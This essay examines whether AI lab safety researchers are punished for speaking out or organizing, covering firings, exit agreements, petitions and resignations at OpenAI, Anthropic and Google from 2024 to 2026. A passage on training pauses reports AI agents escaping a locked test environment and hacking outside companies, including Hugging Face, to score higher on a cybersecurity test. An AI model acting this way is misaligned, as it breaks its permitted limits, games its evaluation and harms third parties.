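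*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports an effort by the president's allies to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". In October a student publication at Stanford joined in with *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), which alleges that effective altruists in Silicon Valley planned a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown and ran it through political committees, charities and research groups.

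Critics also singled out individual employees. Orlowski (2026), in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, attacked Askell's work on Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave, as a product of the movement's agenda. After Coxon resigned, Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that Coxon had belonged to an organized ideological group before OpenAI or Anthropic hired him, and that the group had helped him time his departure. Goertzel, an AI researcher, conceded that Coxon's fear of AI seemed sincere. A manager who believed Goertzel's claims about the group might be more suspicious of applicants with similar connections.

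The US government buys AI and can regulate it, so an executive has a commercial reason to avoid the label even if no employee has ever signed a petition. Outspoken insiders probably helped provoke the attacks of September 2026, which supports the case against organizing. But Sacks began his attacks the year before, when the petitions did not yet exist. Rejecting a few junior applicants would also do little to placate politicians who attack Anthropic's chief executive for his own warnings.

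### Evidence of affiliation screening

The simplest way to test whether this hostility has reached hiring is to check if labs turn away applicants with ties to the safety community. Evidence is "documented" here if an official document or a named person with first-hand knowledge supports it, "reported" if journalists attribute it to unnamed people, and "rumoured" if nobody with first-hand knowledge vouches for it. Almost nothing about such screening is documented.

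The belief that labs screen out such applicants is a rumour. It rests on predictions, like the one in the September 2023 forum thread, and on inference from the hostility that followed Altman's dismissal. No applicant's account of a hostile interview, recruiter's testimony or leaked instruction seems to be widely known. This is only weak evidence against screening, since people who hope to work in a small industry have good reason not to complain.

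OpenAI's published hiring material is compatible with either view. Its *Interview guide* lists "alignment with our mission and values" among the qualities the company looks for, and describes dedication to building safe AI as the one thing all its employees share. An applicant from the safety community might do well on that criterion, but an interviewer who distrusted such people could use it to reject them.

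The most specific account of an interview question concerns Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reports that all candidates go through a culture interview with a specially nominated employee. One anonymous applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Other applicants remembered a milder version, perhaps because interviewers get suggested questions rather than a fixed script, according to a former employee. Axios also reports that Dario Amodei had wondered whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. If anything, the question favours the safety community, since someone who joined out of fear of AI should find it easier than someone who joined for the shares. But it tests commitment, and a candidate can answer it well without any ties to effective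 altruism.

Anthropic's documented hires support the same conclusion. Besides Karnofsky, it hired Carlsmith from Open Philanthropy. He showed his announcement to the company's communications staff before publishing it, so they knew how dangerous he thought their technology was, and he still started the job. But Anthropic grew out of the safety community, so it would be surprising if it shut that community out. OpenAI is a harder test because its chief executive was the target in 2023.

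Six months after the crisis, OpenAI was losing safety researchers, and a rival was hiring them. Jan Leike left in May 2024 for Anthropic, where he did almost the same work. Lazzaro took this as a sign that a company's commitment to safety was becoming an advantage in recruitment, alongside pay packages that reportedly reached $10 million and access to scarce computer chips. Leike was among the best-known people in his field, so his hiring is weak evidence about the prospects of a recent graduate whose résumé lists a fellowship in AI safety, but it does make an industry-wide aversion to safety people unlikely.

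OpenAI later hired from Anthropic, from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that does similar work. These employers are close to the centre of the safety community, and a company that refused to hire anyone from that community would not recruit there. OpenAI might still screen more narrowly. It needs safety specialists, and there are few outside this community, so it might accept them on a safety team but avoid people with the same connections for product work or senior management.

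If Goertzel is right about Coxon's past, Coxon's career is further evidence that the labs did not screen effectively. Two frontier labs in succession hired a man who, by Goertzel's account, already belonged to an organized network of people alarmed by AI. Either the labs did not look for such connections, or they knew about them and did not mind. They might check more carefully now.

Some effective altruists were also distancing themselves from OpenAI. In 2024 they urged 80,000 Hours to remove the company from its job board, and wanted the movement's main conference to stop giving it a place at the careers fair. Only the companies have the figures on applications and rejections needed to tell whether effective altruists were avoiding them or being turned away.

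A company that hires safety researchers may still not trust them. OpenAI dismissed two in April 2024, five months after Altman's return. It fired three more in October 2026 and said they had committed a "breach of trust", according to ABC News.

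## Dismissals and departures of safety staff, 2024 to early 2026

Between early 2024 and early 2026, safety staff who disagreed with their employers mostly wrote memos, asked for more resources, argued with executives and, if that failed, resigned. No lab faced a mass staff petition over the pace of AI development then. If managers punished these employees anyway, not organizing protects staff less than the backlash argument assumes. The employees would have had little influence to lose by organizing if managers mostly ignored them.

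### What lab employees said privately

Some lab employees were keeping quiet in early 2024 to protect their influence. The US State Department had commissioned the company Gladstone AI to study the national security risks of advanced AI. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and published its report in March 2024. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes one employee who thought their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another employee's lab expected to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon, meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as a person, and the employee worried that the lab could not contain it.

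Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said many of these people were struggling with whether to blow the whistle. They thought they would probably lose their ability to influence key decisions if they went public. They evidently believed they had influence worth protecting, which counts against the view that insiders have nothing to lose. But Harris did not say how many thought so or where they worked. He also described Gladstone as a kind of clearing house for worried researchers, so it probably heard from an unrepresentative group. People who stay at a company they distrust also have a motive to overrate what they can achieve there.

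### The dismissals of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had voted to remove Altman. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The story relied on one unnamed source and did not establish what the two had leaked. The Decoder speculated in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* that the leak concerned Q*, a secret OpenAI project, but its only evidence was that the researchers' work seemed to fit.

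Aschenbrenner gave his side in a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023 he had written a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithms. He showed it to a few colleagues and members of the leadership, who mostly found it helpful. After OpenAI had a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. They apparently pressed management about security, and management was very unhappy with him. He received a formal warning, and he says someone from human resources told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

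In the spring of 2024 a lawyer questioned him. By his account, the lawyer asked for his views on AGI and the government's role in it, whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had done during the board crisis. OpenAI also searched his files and found a planning document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He says that he had first removed a sensitive detail and that colleagues routinely shared ideas this way. When he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, although it had already publicly announced a four-year plan for Superalignment.

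He also says OpenAI told him that it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of his earlier warning over the security memo. The company's lesser accusations were that he had not been forthcoming, since he did not at first remember who had received the document, and that he discussed policy with outsiders in ways it disliked.

OpenAI has said little in reply. It did not respond to questions for Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. In *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*, Al-Sibai cites a statement that OpenAI shared the former employee's commitment to safe AGI but disagreed with how he described its work. Zvi cautions in *OpenAI #8* that the public has heard only one side and cannot know what is missing from it.

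Aschenbrenner admits that he sent the document and was probably annoying about security, so OpenAI may have had a real rule to enforce. It matters whether colleagues who shared similar documents kept their jobs, but OpenAI has not published anything that would settle this. If his account is accurate, his dismissal is the clearest example of backlash against an employee who had not organized. He had taken his complaint to the company's board, whose job was to supervise management, and had refused to sign the November 2023 letter demanding that the board resign, the one mass action OpenAI's staff took.

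The alleged questions about loyalty are more relevant to the backlash argument than the leak is. An employer that asks whether a whole team is loyal has begun to judge people by their group. But the suspicion seems to have come from the directors' attempt to remove Altman, since safety staff had not campaigned for anything. The man under suspicion had also kept his criticism of the company's security inside the company, so his case is poor support for advising others to do the same.

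Aschenbrenner turned down close to a million dollars in equity rather than sign the restrictive exit agreement it required. Two months after his dismissal he published a long essay on the future of AI, which went viral. According to Fortune (2025), he then made it the investment thesis of a hedge fund. He no longer had access to OpenAI, but his audience was much larger than before. Far less is known about Izmailov. Outsiders don't know what he shared or whether he had criticized anyone, so they cannot use his dismissal as evidence for either side.

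### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023. To show that it was serious about controlling superhuman AI, the company publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, mainly time on the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and it is the scarcest resource in AI research. Aschenbrenner says the promise helped recruit many of the team's members.

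Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to that amount. It got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

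The wording of OpenAI's promise makes it hard to say exactly when the company broke it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, an amount that became a smaller share of its total as it grew. OpenAI did not tell the team how it would spread this over the four years. Equal instalments would have been 5% a year, or a little over 4% by the time OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. One of Kahn's sources pointed out that the company could also have meant 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. In that case, OpenAI might not yet have been behind when it disbanded the team, but the team could no longer receive the rest.

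Kahn's six sources agreed on the main point, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. The sources were anonymous, several may have been on the losing side of the argument, and any research group will complain that it has too few chips. Their account is still strong evidence that quiet influence was weak, because the team could not get the resources for its work even with a co-founder in charge and a public promise from the company.

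Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's problems began. Five said they worsened after the board crisis, while one said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, management may have been punishing the team for Sutskever's vote against Altman, or the team may have lost its advocate. Sutskever never resumed work after Altman returned, and nobody else on the team had enough standing to win arguments over compute. If the sixth is right, even Sutskever could not get the compute OpenAI had promised. Either way, the team's influence depended heavily on Sutskever, and the team lost it after a dispute in which most of its members had no part.

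### Why Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo left

Sutskever and Leike announced their departures in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Goldman and Kahn (2024) cite a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's broader research.

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including on security and monitoring. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He complained that he had lost the argument, even though he was an executive and much closer to the decisions than most safety researchers. He did not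 claim that anyone had punished him.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to improve with each new model. They wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on systems that did not exist yet. They could therefore say they were changing the kind of safety work OpenAI did, not abandoning it, but the change still disadvantaged the staff hired to work on those future systems.

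Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle AGI responsibly. In August he said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He said the departures were not coordinated: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." He also said that OpenAI was increasingly marginalizing people whose main concern was AGI safety.

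According to the backlash argument, organizing will leave a lab with fewer cautious people. By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI lost nearly half of one such group within months without any organizing campaign. He could not speak for everyone who left, and at least one of them contradicted him: John Schulman, a co-founder who moved to Anthropic that August to concentrate on alignment, said publicly that he was not leaving for lack of support for such research at OpenAI. Some of the people who stayed moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

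Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. He was describing something closer to editorial control, which can suppress a finding even when its author does not fear punishment. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it was for AGI, partly supported this account when he left in October 2024. He wrote that the limits on what he could publish had become too much, though he thought it reasonable for a company to have some.

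OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about risk crucial. Without a list of the papers OpenAI blocked or altered, outsiders cannot judge how much research it suppressed. Kokotajlo thought he had probably made a positive difference at the company, but wished he had left sooner.

### The exit agreements

Most people who left OpenAI before May 2024 had a strong financial reason not to say why. Employees received much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes theirs in stages, as they work there. Departing employees who refused to sign a secret, lifelong agreement not to criticize OpenAI could lose equity that had already vested. They normally had 60 days to decide, though Gizmodo reports that some got only a week. OpenAI also controlled the occasional sales at which former staff could sell their equity, so it could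 hurt them financially without formally taking any equity away.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, although the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would do that, so the silence of other former employees before May 2024 is poor evidence of whether they were satisfied. William Saunders, for instance, left the Superalignment team in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why.

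Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces Altman's response, in which he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. Documents that Vox obtained make his claim not to have known harder to believe. According to Gizmodo, some of those containing the provision bore the signatures of Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, though executives do sign papers they haven't read closely. The threat worked whether or not Altman knew of it or OpenAI ever carried it out, because employees had to decide without knowing what the company would do.

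After about a week of press coverage, OpenAI began releasing most former employees from their promises not to criticize the company. The change took a few people willing to risk their equity and a journalist who published the documents, after private objections had failed.

### The "right to warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" open letter. Kokotajlo was among its organizers. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about the risks of AI. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid such criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels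 had failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found few specifics in the accusations. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times story on the letter concerned Microsoft, which some employees believed had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail, but said that people who sign such letters rarely describe what safe development would look like in practice.

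The letter was a small case of organized safety pressure, and it is hard to credit it with much change at OpenAI. In May, before the letter appeared, the company had begun to release people from the exit agreements and had announced a new safety and security committee. It had also created a hotline for anonymous concerns, and in August it added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. The resignations or the press coverage could have prompted any of these steps. The letter could have prompted the later ones, but the first two came before it was published.

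The letter is also a poor test of backlash, because all the current OpenAI employees who signed it did so anonymously and management had no names to act on. They clearly expected signing openly to harm them, but their expectation isn't evidence that it would have.

### The end of the AGI Readiness team

OpenAI closed another team at the end of 2024. The AGI Readiness team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, particularly the danger that a few companies would control too much of the technology. Rosie Campbell, one of its members, described its end in May 2026 as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that OpenAI offered the team's members a chance to find other jobs in the company. Campbell did not see one that would let her continue the work she cared about, so she left. (The same report has her placing the end of Superalignment in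 late 2024 too, but news stories from the time put it in May.)

Campbell testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products. She had also worried that the directors who joined after the board crisis lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Musk's lawyers called her because her evidence helped their case, but she gave it under oath and faced cross-examination. She did not describe any punishment, and OpenAI invited the team's members to apply for other jobs, which it probably would not have done if it were determined to get rid of them. Like Leike's resignation, her departure is evidence that quiet influence was weak, since the members could not keep the team going when the company's priorities changed.

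### Tighter control of information in 2025

The labs restricted access to information considerably in 2025, and most of the new rules had a plausible purpose unrelated to critics. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sped up a security overhaul after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of building that model by copying from OpenAI's own. Under a practice OpenAI called "tenting", only employees admitted to a secret project could discuss it. The company also moved sensitive technology onto computers with no internet connection and put fingerprint scanners on some doors. Anthropic tightened its security in May, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its new measures included requiring a second person's approval for access to the model's weights.

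Rules meant to prevent theft should apply to everyone and protect what a thief would want, such as weights and algorithms. These rules mostly did both. They also resemble what Aschenbrenner had asked for in 2023. Many technical staff had told Gladstone that the labs' security could not withstand a determined attacker. Rules aimed at critics would instead keep safety staff away from test results and incident reports, which are embarrassing to a company but of little use to a rival, or restrict them more than colleagues in similar jobs.

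Tenting could serve either purpose, because a safety researcher outside the tent cannot object to a model they don't know exists. It gave managers a new way to exclude people without explaining why, but we can't tell whether it weakened safety staff because OpenAI has not published whom it let in.

Google DeepMind's limits on publishing are closer to what Kokotajlo complained about. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder to publish research, including by delaying strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Former researchers said it was especially reluctant to release findings that rivals could exploit or that made its Gemini models compare poorly with competitors' models. Protecting ideas from rivals is ordinary business. Withholding unflattering comparisons protects the company's reputation and deprives outsiders of evidence about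 safety, but it does not show that managers distrusted the researchers.

### The departures of early 2026

News of three more departures emerged within a few days in February 2026. They differ too much to be treated as a single wave of protest.

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, one of its top safety executives, after she opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content in ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee. According to CNN, which cites The Wall Street Journal, she called the accusation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said that her dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. If she is right, OpenAI punished a senior insider for an internal objection, which would make the case, like Aschenbrenner's, an example of backlash without organizing, but if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissal had no bearing on safety. Neither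 the timing of the complaint against her nor the company's handling of similar complaints is public, so the case is too disputed to support either view.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with an open letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values truly govern actions, but he gave no example and did not say exactly why he was leaving. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. That correction made his departure sound less important, but it is not a reprisal. The letter is too vague to count as evidence that Anthropic ignored its safety staff, though readers who already thought so could find support in it.

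Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay about the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that people had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and beliefs about God because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that advertising gave the company a reason to use what they had said to manipulate them. She did not say that OpenAI had pushed her out. Her resignation shows that an insider thought she could do more by leaving than by staying, and it suggests that internal doubts had not changed the plan. But advertising is a very different subject from catastrophic risk, and a company might listen to its researchers on one and not the other.

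That same week, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to promote the goal of making AGI benefit everyone. It was at least the third such team OpenAI had closed in less than two years, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Companies often reorganize, and members of a disbanded team may continue their work elsewhere in the company. But they no longer have their own budget or a leader who can argue for it, so executives face less opposition when they want to overrule them.

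## What organized staff have won since June 2026

In the summer of 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began to press for caution openly and in groups, and several later decisions matched what they wanted. During the same months, there were alarming safety incidents and the public grew more hostile to the AI industry. Either could have led to the same decisions, so the order of events matters in judging how much credit the staff deserve.

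### How Greg Brockman dropped a $25 million gift

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a kind of American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, and it supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million in 2025. In February 2026 the super PAC told The New York Times that a second gift of the same size would arrive by the end of March, but it did not arrive then or in the following three months (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

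Brockman called his donation personal, but some employees saw it as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. In May they took their concerns to the global affairs team, which handles the company's policy work. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* cites one employee who said staff pressed the team's head, Chris Lehane, at a tense meeting to clarify OpenAI's connection to the super PAC.

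OpenAI responded on June 1 with the blog post that, as Lovely reports, Jason Kwon had previewed for employees. The company wrote that no outside political group spoke for it, and criticized campaigns that pose as grassroots movements. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, was pleased that staff could now show the post to people who work in Congress. Transformer found the post incomplete. Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC Leading the Future, and in May the director of an affiliated group had named OpenAI among his funders in a text message. OpenAI and the super PAC both deny that the company gave any money.

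Ten days after the post, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack. He said he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". He never announced this publicly, and The New York Times revealed it only on September 30. By then some staff had started donating to the Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who want tighter safety rules. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven of them gave more than $215,000.

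Executives seldom give staff discontent as a reason for changing course, so Brockman's message is unusually good evidence that staff pressure mattered. But he was writing to employees, so he would naturally have stressed their feelings. He may also have been having doubts already, since the first payment date had passed at least a month before the meeting with Lehane. In a May interview he said that he disagreed with some of the super PAC's spending. Customers were applying pressure too. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports a claim by QuitGPT, a boycott campaign, that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT by mid-June. The Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI. Staff probably settled a decision that was already in doubt.

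The donation Brockman did not make was more than 100 times as large as the seven employees' donations, so pressing him narrowed the gap between the two super PACs far more than the employees' own money could. But the concession cost OpenAI nothing, because the money was Brockman's, and Leading the Future still had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

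On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world deliberately slow such research if necessary.

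The petition had 1,134 signatories at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 by September, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* includes a count from the evening of the launch, with 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, including Google DeepMind. Based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, that was 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and about 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These figures are rough because the person who made the count searched the petition's web page for each company's name.

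Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Anthropic's signatories included its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Meta AI's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the petition as companies. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

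An Anthropic employee who signed was therefore agreeing with the chief executive and took very little risk. The petition is a very poor test of backlash because managers had nothing to punish. At most, it shows that managers do not treat every coordinated statement as a challenge to their authority.

The companies' support was hardly a concession either. On June 4, almost eight weeks before the petition, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Both managements had their own reasons to want a way to slow everyone down, especially since the petition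 asked neither of them to slow down alone.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, complained that the petition understated the danger. In reply, thezvi argues that a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures, and fewer important ones. This is probably right, but it means the organizers got executives to sign by asking for something executives already wanted.

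The petition may have been more useful as cover for bolder opinions. Its website carries 76 personal comments, many stronger than the petition's own text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment there, thought that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Both were commenting on a petition that their employer had endorsed, which was surely safer than publishing a protest alone. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed to help establish that people across the industry see a possible need for coordination. Employees have less reason to keep quiet about a worry when they know that hundreds of colleagues share it.

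### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who backed him

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. He had spent three years at the two companies researching how to train AI models. He thought that people at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and that employees' stock didn't begin to vest until six. He therefore left without his shares, which made it harder to accuse him of exaggerating the power of Anthropic's technology to promote the company.

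Three safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right that people there believed AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that the third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

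There is no public sign that Anthropic dismissed, demoted or disciplined any of the three for this. Benton has since left, but he says he chose to leave so that he could hold AI companies accountable from outside. Outsiders would not see milder penalties, such as being left out of a meeting, so the three may still have faced some. But Hubinger had publicly said that his employer lacked a plan for the central problem it was founded to solve, and a vindictive management would likely have punished him for that.

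Their opinions were close to those of their bosses. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had warned days earlier that AI was entering a frightening, uncontrollable phase. Amodei had signed the July petition. Hubinger and Marks mostly confirmed how dangerous insiders think AI is, and made no joint demand that Anthropic would have had to refuse. Their experience is better evidence of how much candour Anthropic tolerates than of what would happen to staff who tried to stop a launch.

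The timing gave managers reasons both to punish the researchers and to leave them alone. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the warning could complicate the sale, according to The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*. But dismissing a senior safety researcher would have drawn even more attention to the warning. The sale still went ahead on November 19 and raised more than $81 billion, the most in history, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*.

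Coxon mainly won attention. His post passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's similar complaint on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026 got about 1 million. Within roughly 48 hours, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument explains the difference, since more senior people had already made it. Between February and September, most Americans had turned against new data centres, which AI runs on. By September, 64% thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about their electricity bills. Lichtenberg also points out that a post can spread because it happens to become visible early and people then repeat it because others have. The support of colleagues who stayed was new and probably helped, but another resignation letter is unlikely to have the same effect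 in a year when the public is less receptive.

### Bills in Illinois and California

Staff have a stronger claim to have changed OpenAI's position on state laws. In the spring of 2026, the company supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and employees said they were disappointed. Transformer reports that within weeks OpenAI had dropped that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. It later backed a California bill on independent auditing, though Curi says it did so only "at the 11th hour".

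OpenAI attributes its positions to the growing abilities of its own technology, but Curi's sources close to the companies say executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and preferred shaping the rules to fighting them. Endorsing a bill at the last minute fits that account well, because a company that expects to lose can gain some goodwill by changing sides shortly before the vote, whatever its researchers think. OpenAI also had a strategic reason to support state laws. Lehane argued that SB 315 and similar laws in New York and California could set the standard for a federal law, which might suit the company better than 50 different sets of rules.

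The behaviour of other groups helps a little in choosing between these explanations. Build American AI, an affiliate of the super PAC Leading the Future, endorsed SB 315 after it had passed, soon after OpenAI did. Leading the Future itself came to support New York's law after spending millions against the law's sponsor. Neither group employs AI safety researchers, so either they were following OpenAI or the politics had changed for everyone. But a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both laws. The venture capital firm faced the same public mood as OpenAI but did not employ hundreds of worried researchers. This comparison favours the staff's account only slightly, because an investor has different interests from a lab, and a large lab can afford the paperwork of a safety law more easily than the small companies such a firm invests in.

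In Illinois, employees raised a specific objection before the company changed its mind, and the change met that objection. For California, only general testimony from researchers and other employees supports their claim, and OpenAI's late endorsement suggests that they won the argument narrowly at best.

### Pauses in training

Many of the worried employees want slower development above all, but the evidence that they have caused any is weak. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated cases in which their models had taken unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests. Nolan presents these pauses as partly a response to the concerns that had led to the July petition. Altman, however, said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI's pause, and he had already mentioned the pause on a podcast by the day after the petition appeared. Since the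 pause was already under way, the petition can hardly have caused it. OpenAI's pause was also short, and on August 28 the company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time.

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Anthropic made this delay unilaterally, which the July petition's signatories had not requested and had described as hard for any company under competitive pressure.

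Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If true, that rules out the best explanation for OpenAI's pause in July, but other causes are possible. Amodei had signed the petition and may have acted on his own beliefs. Outsiders were also pressing him. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that on November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led a public statement about the risks Anthropic was taking. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed it. The delay also came eleven days after the share sale, too late for a slower schedule to deter investors from buying. Anthropic's researchers had been saying similar things for months and may well have influenced him, but no message like Brockman's has come to light in which Amodei gives staff pressure as his reason.

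### Why scarce researchers have leverage

The best AI researchers can influence their employers because there are very few of them and every lab wants them. Curi reports that in 2025 competition raised pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A lab that loses one of them loses their future work, possibly to a competitor. Executives know this, so researchers don't need to threaten to leave. Criticizing their employer on social media is enough to suggest that they might. An OpenAI investor told Curi that the heads of AI companies must prioritize safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their top researchers.

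This also explains which demands succeed. A second gift to a super PAC, of $25 million, would have helped politicians but not OpenAI's products. If going ahead with it carried even a small risk of losing one researcher whose pay package was worth several times as much, the company was better off dropping it. Supporting a transparency bill is a bigger concession, but rivals have to obey the law too. Delaying a new model immediately puts a lab behind its rivals, so staff would need a much more serious threat to win a delay.

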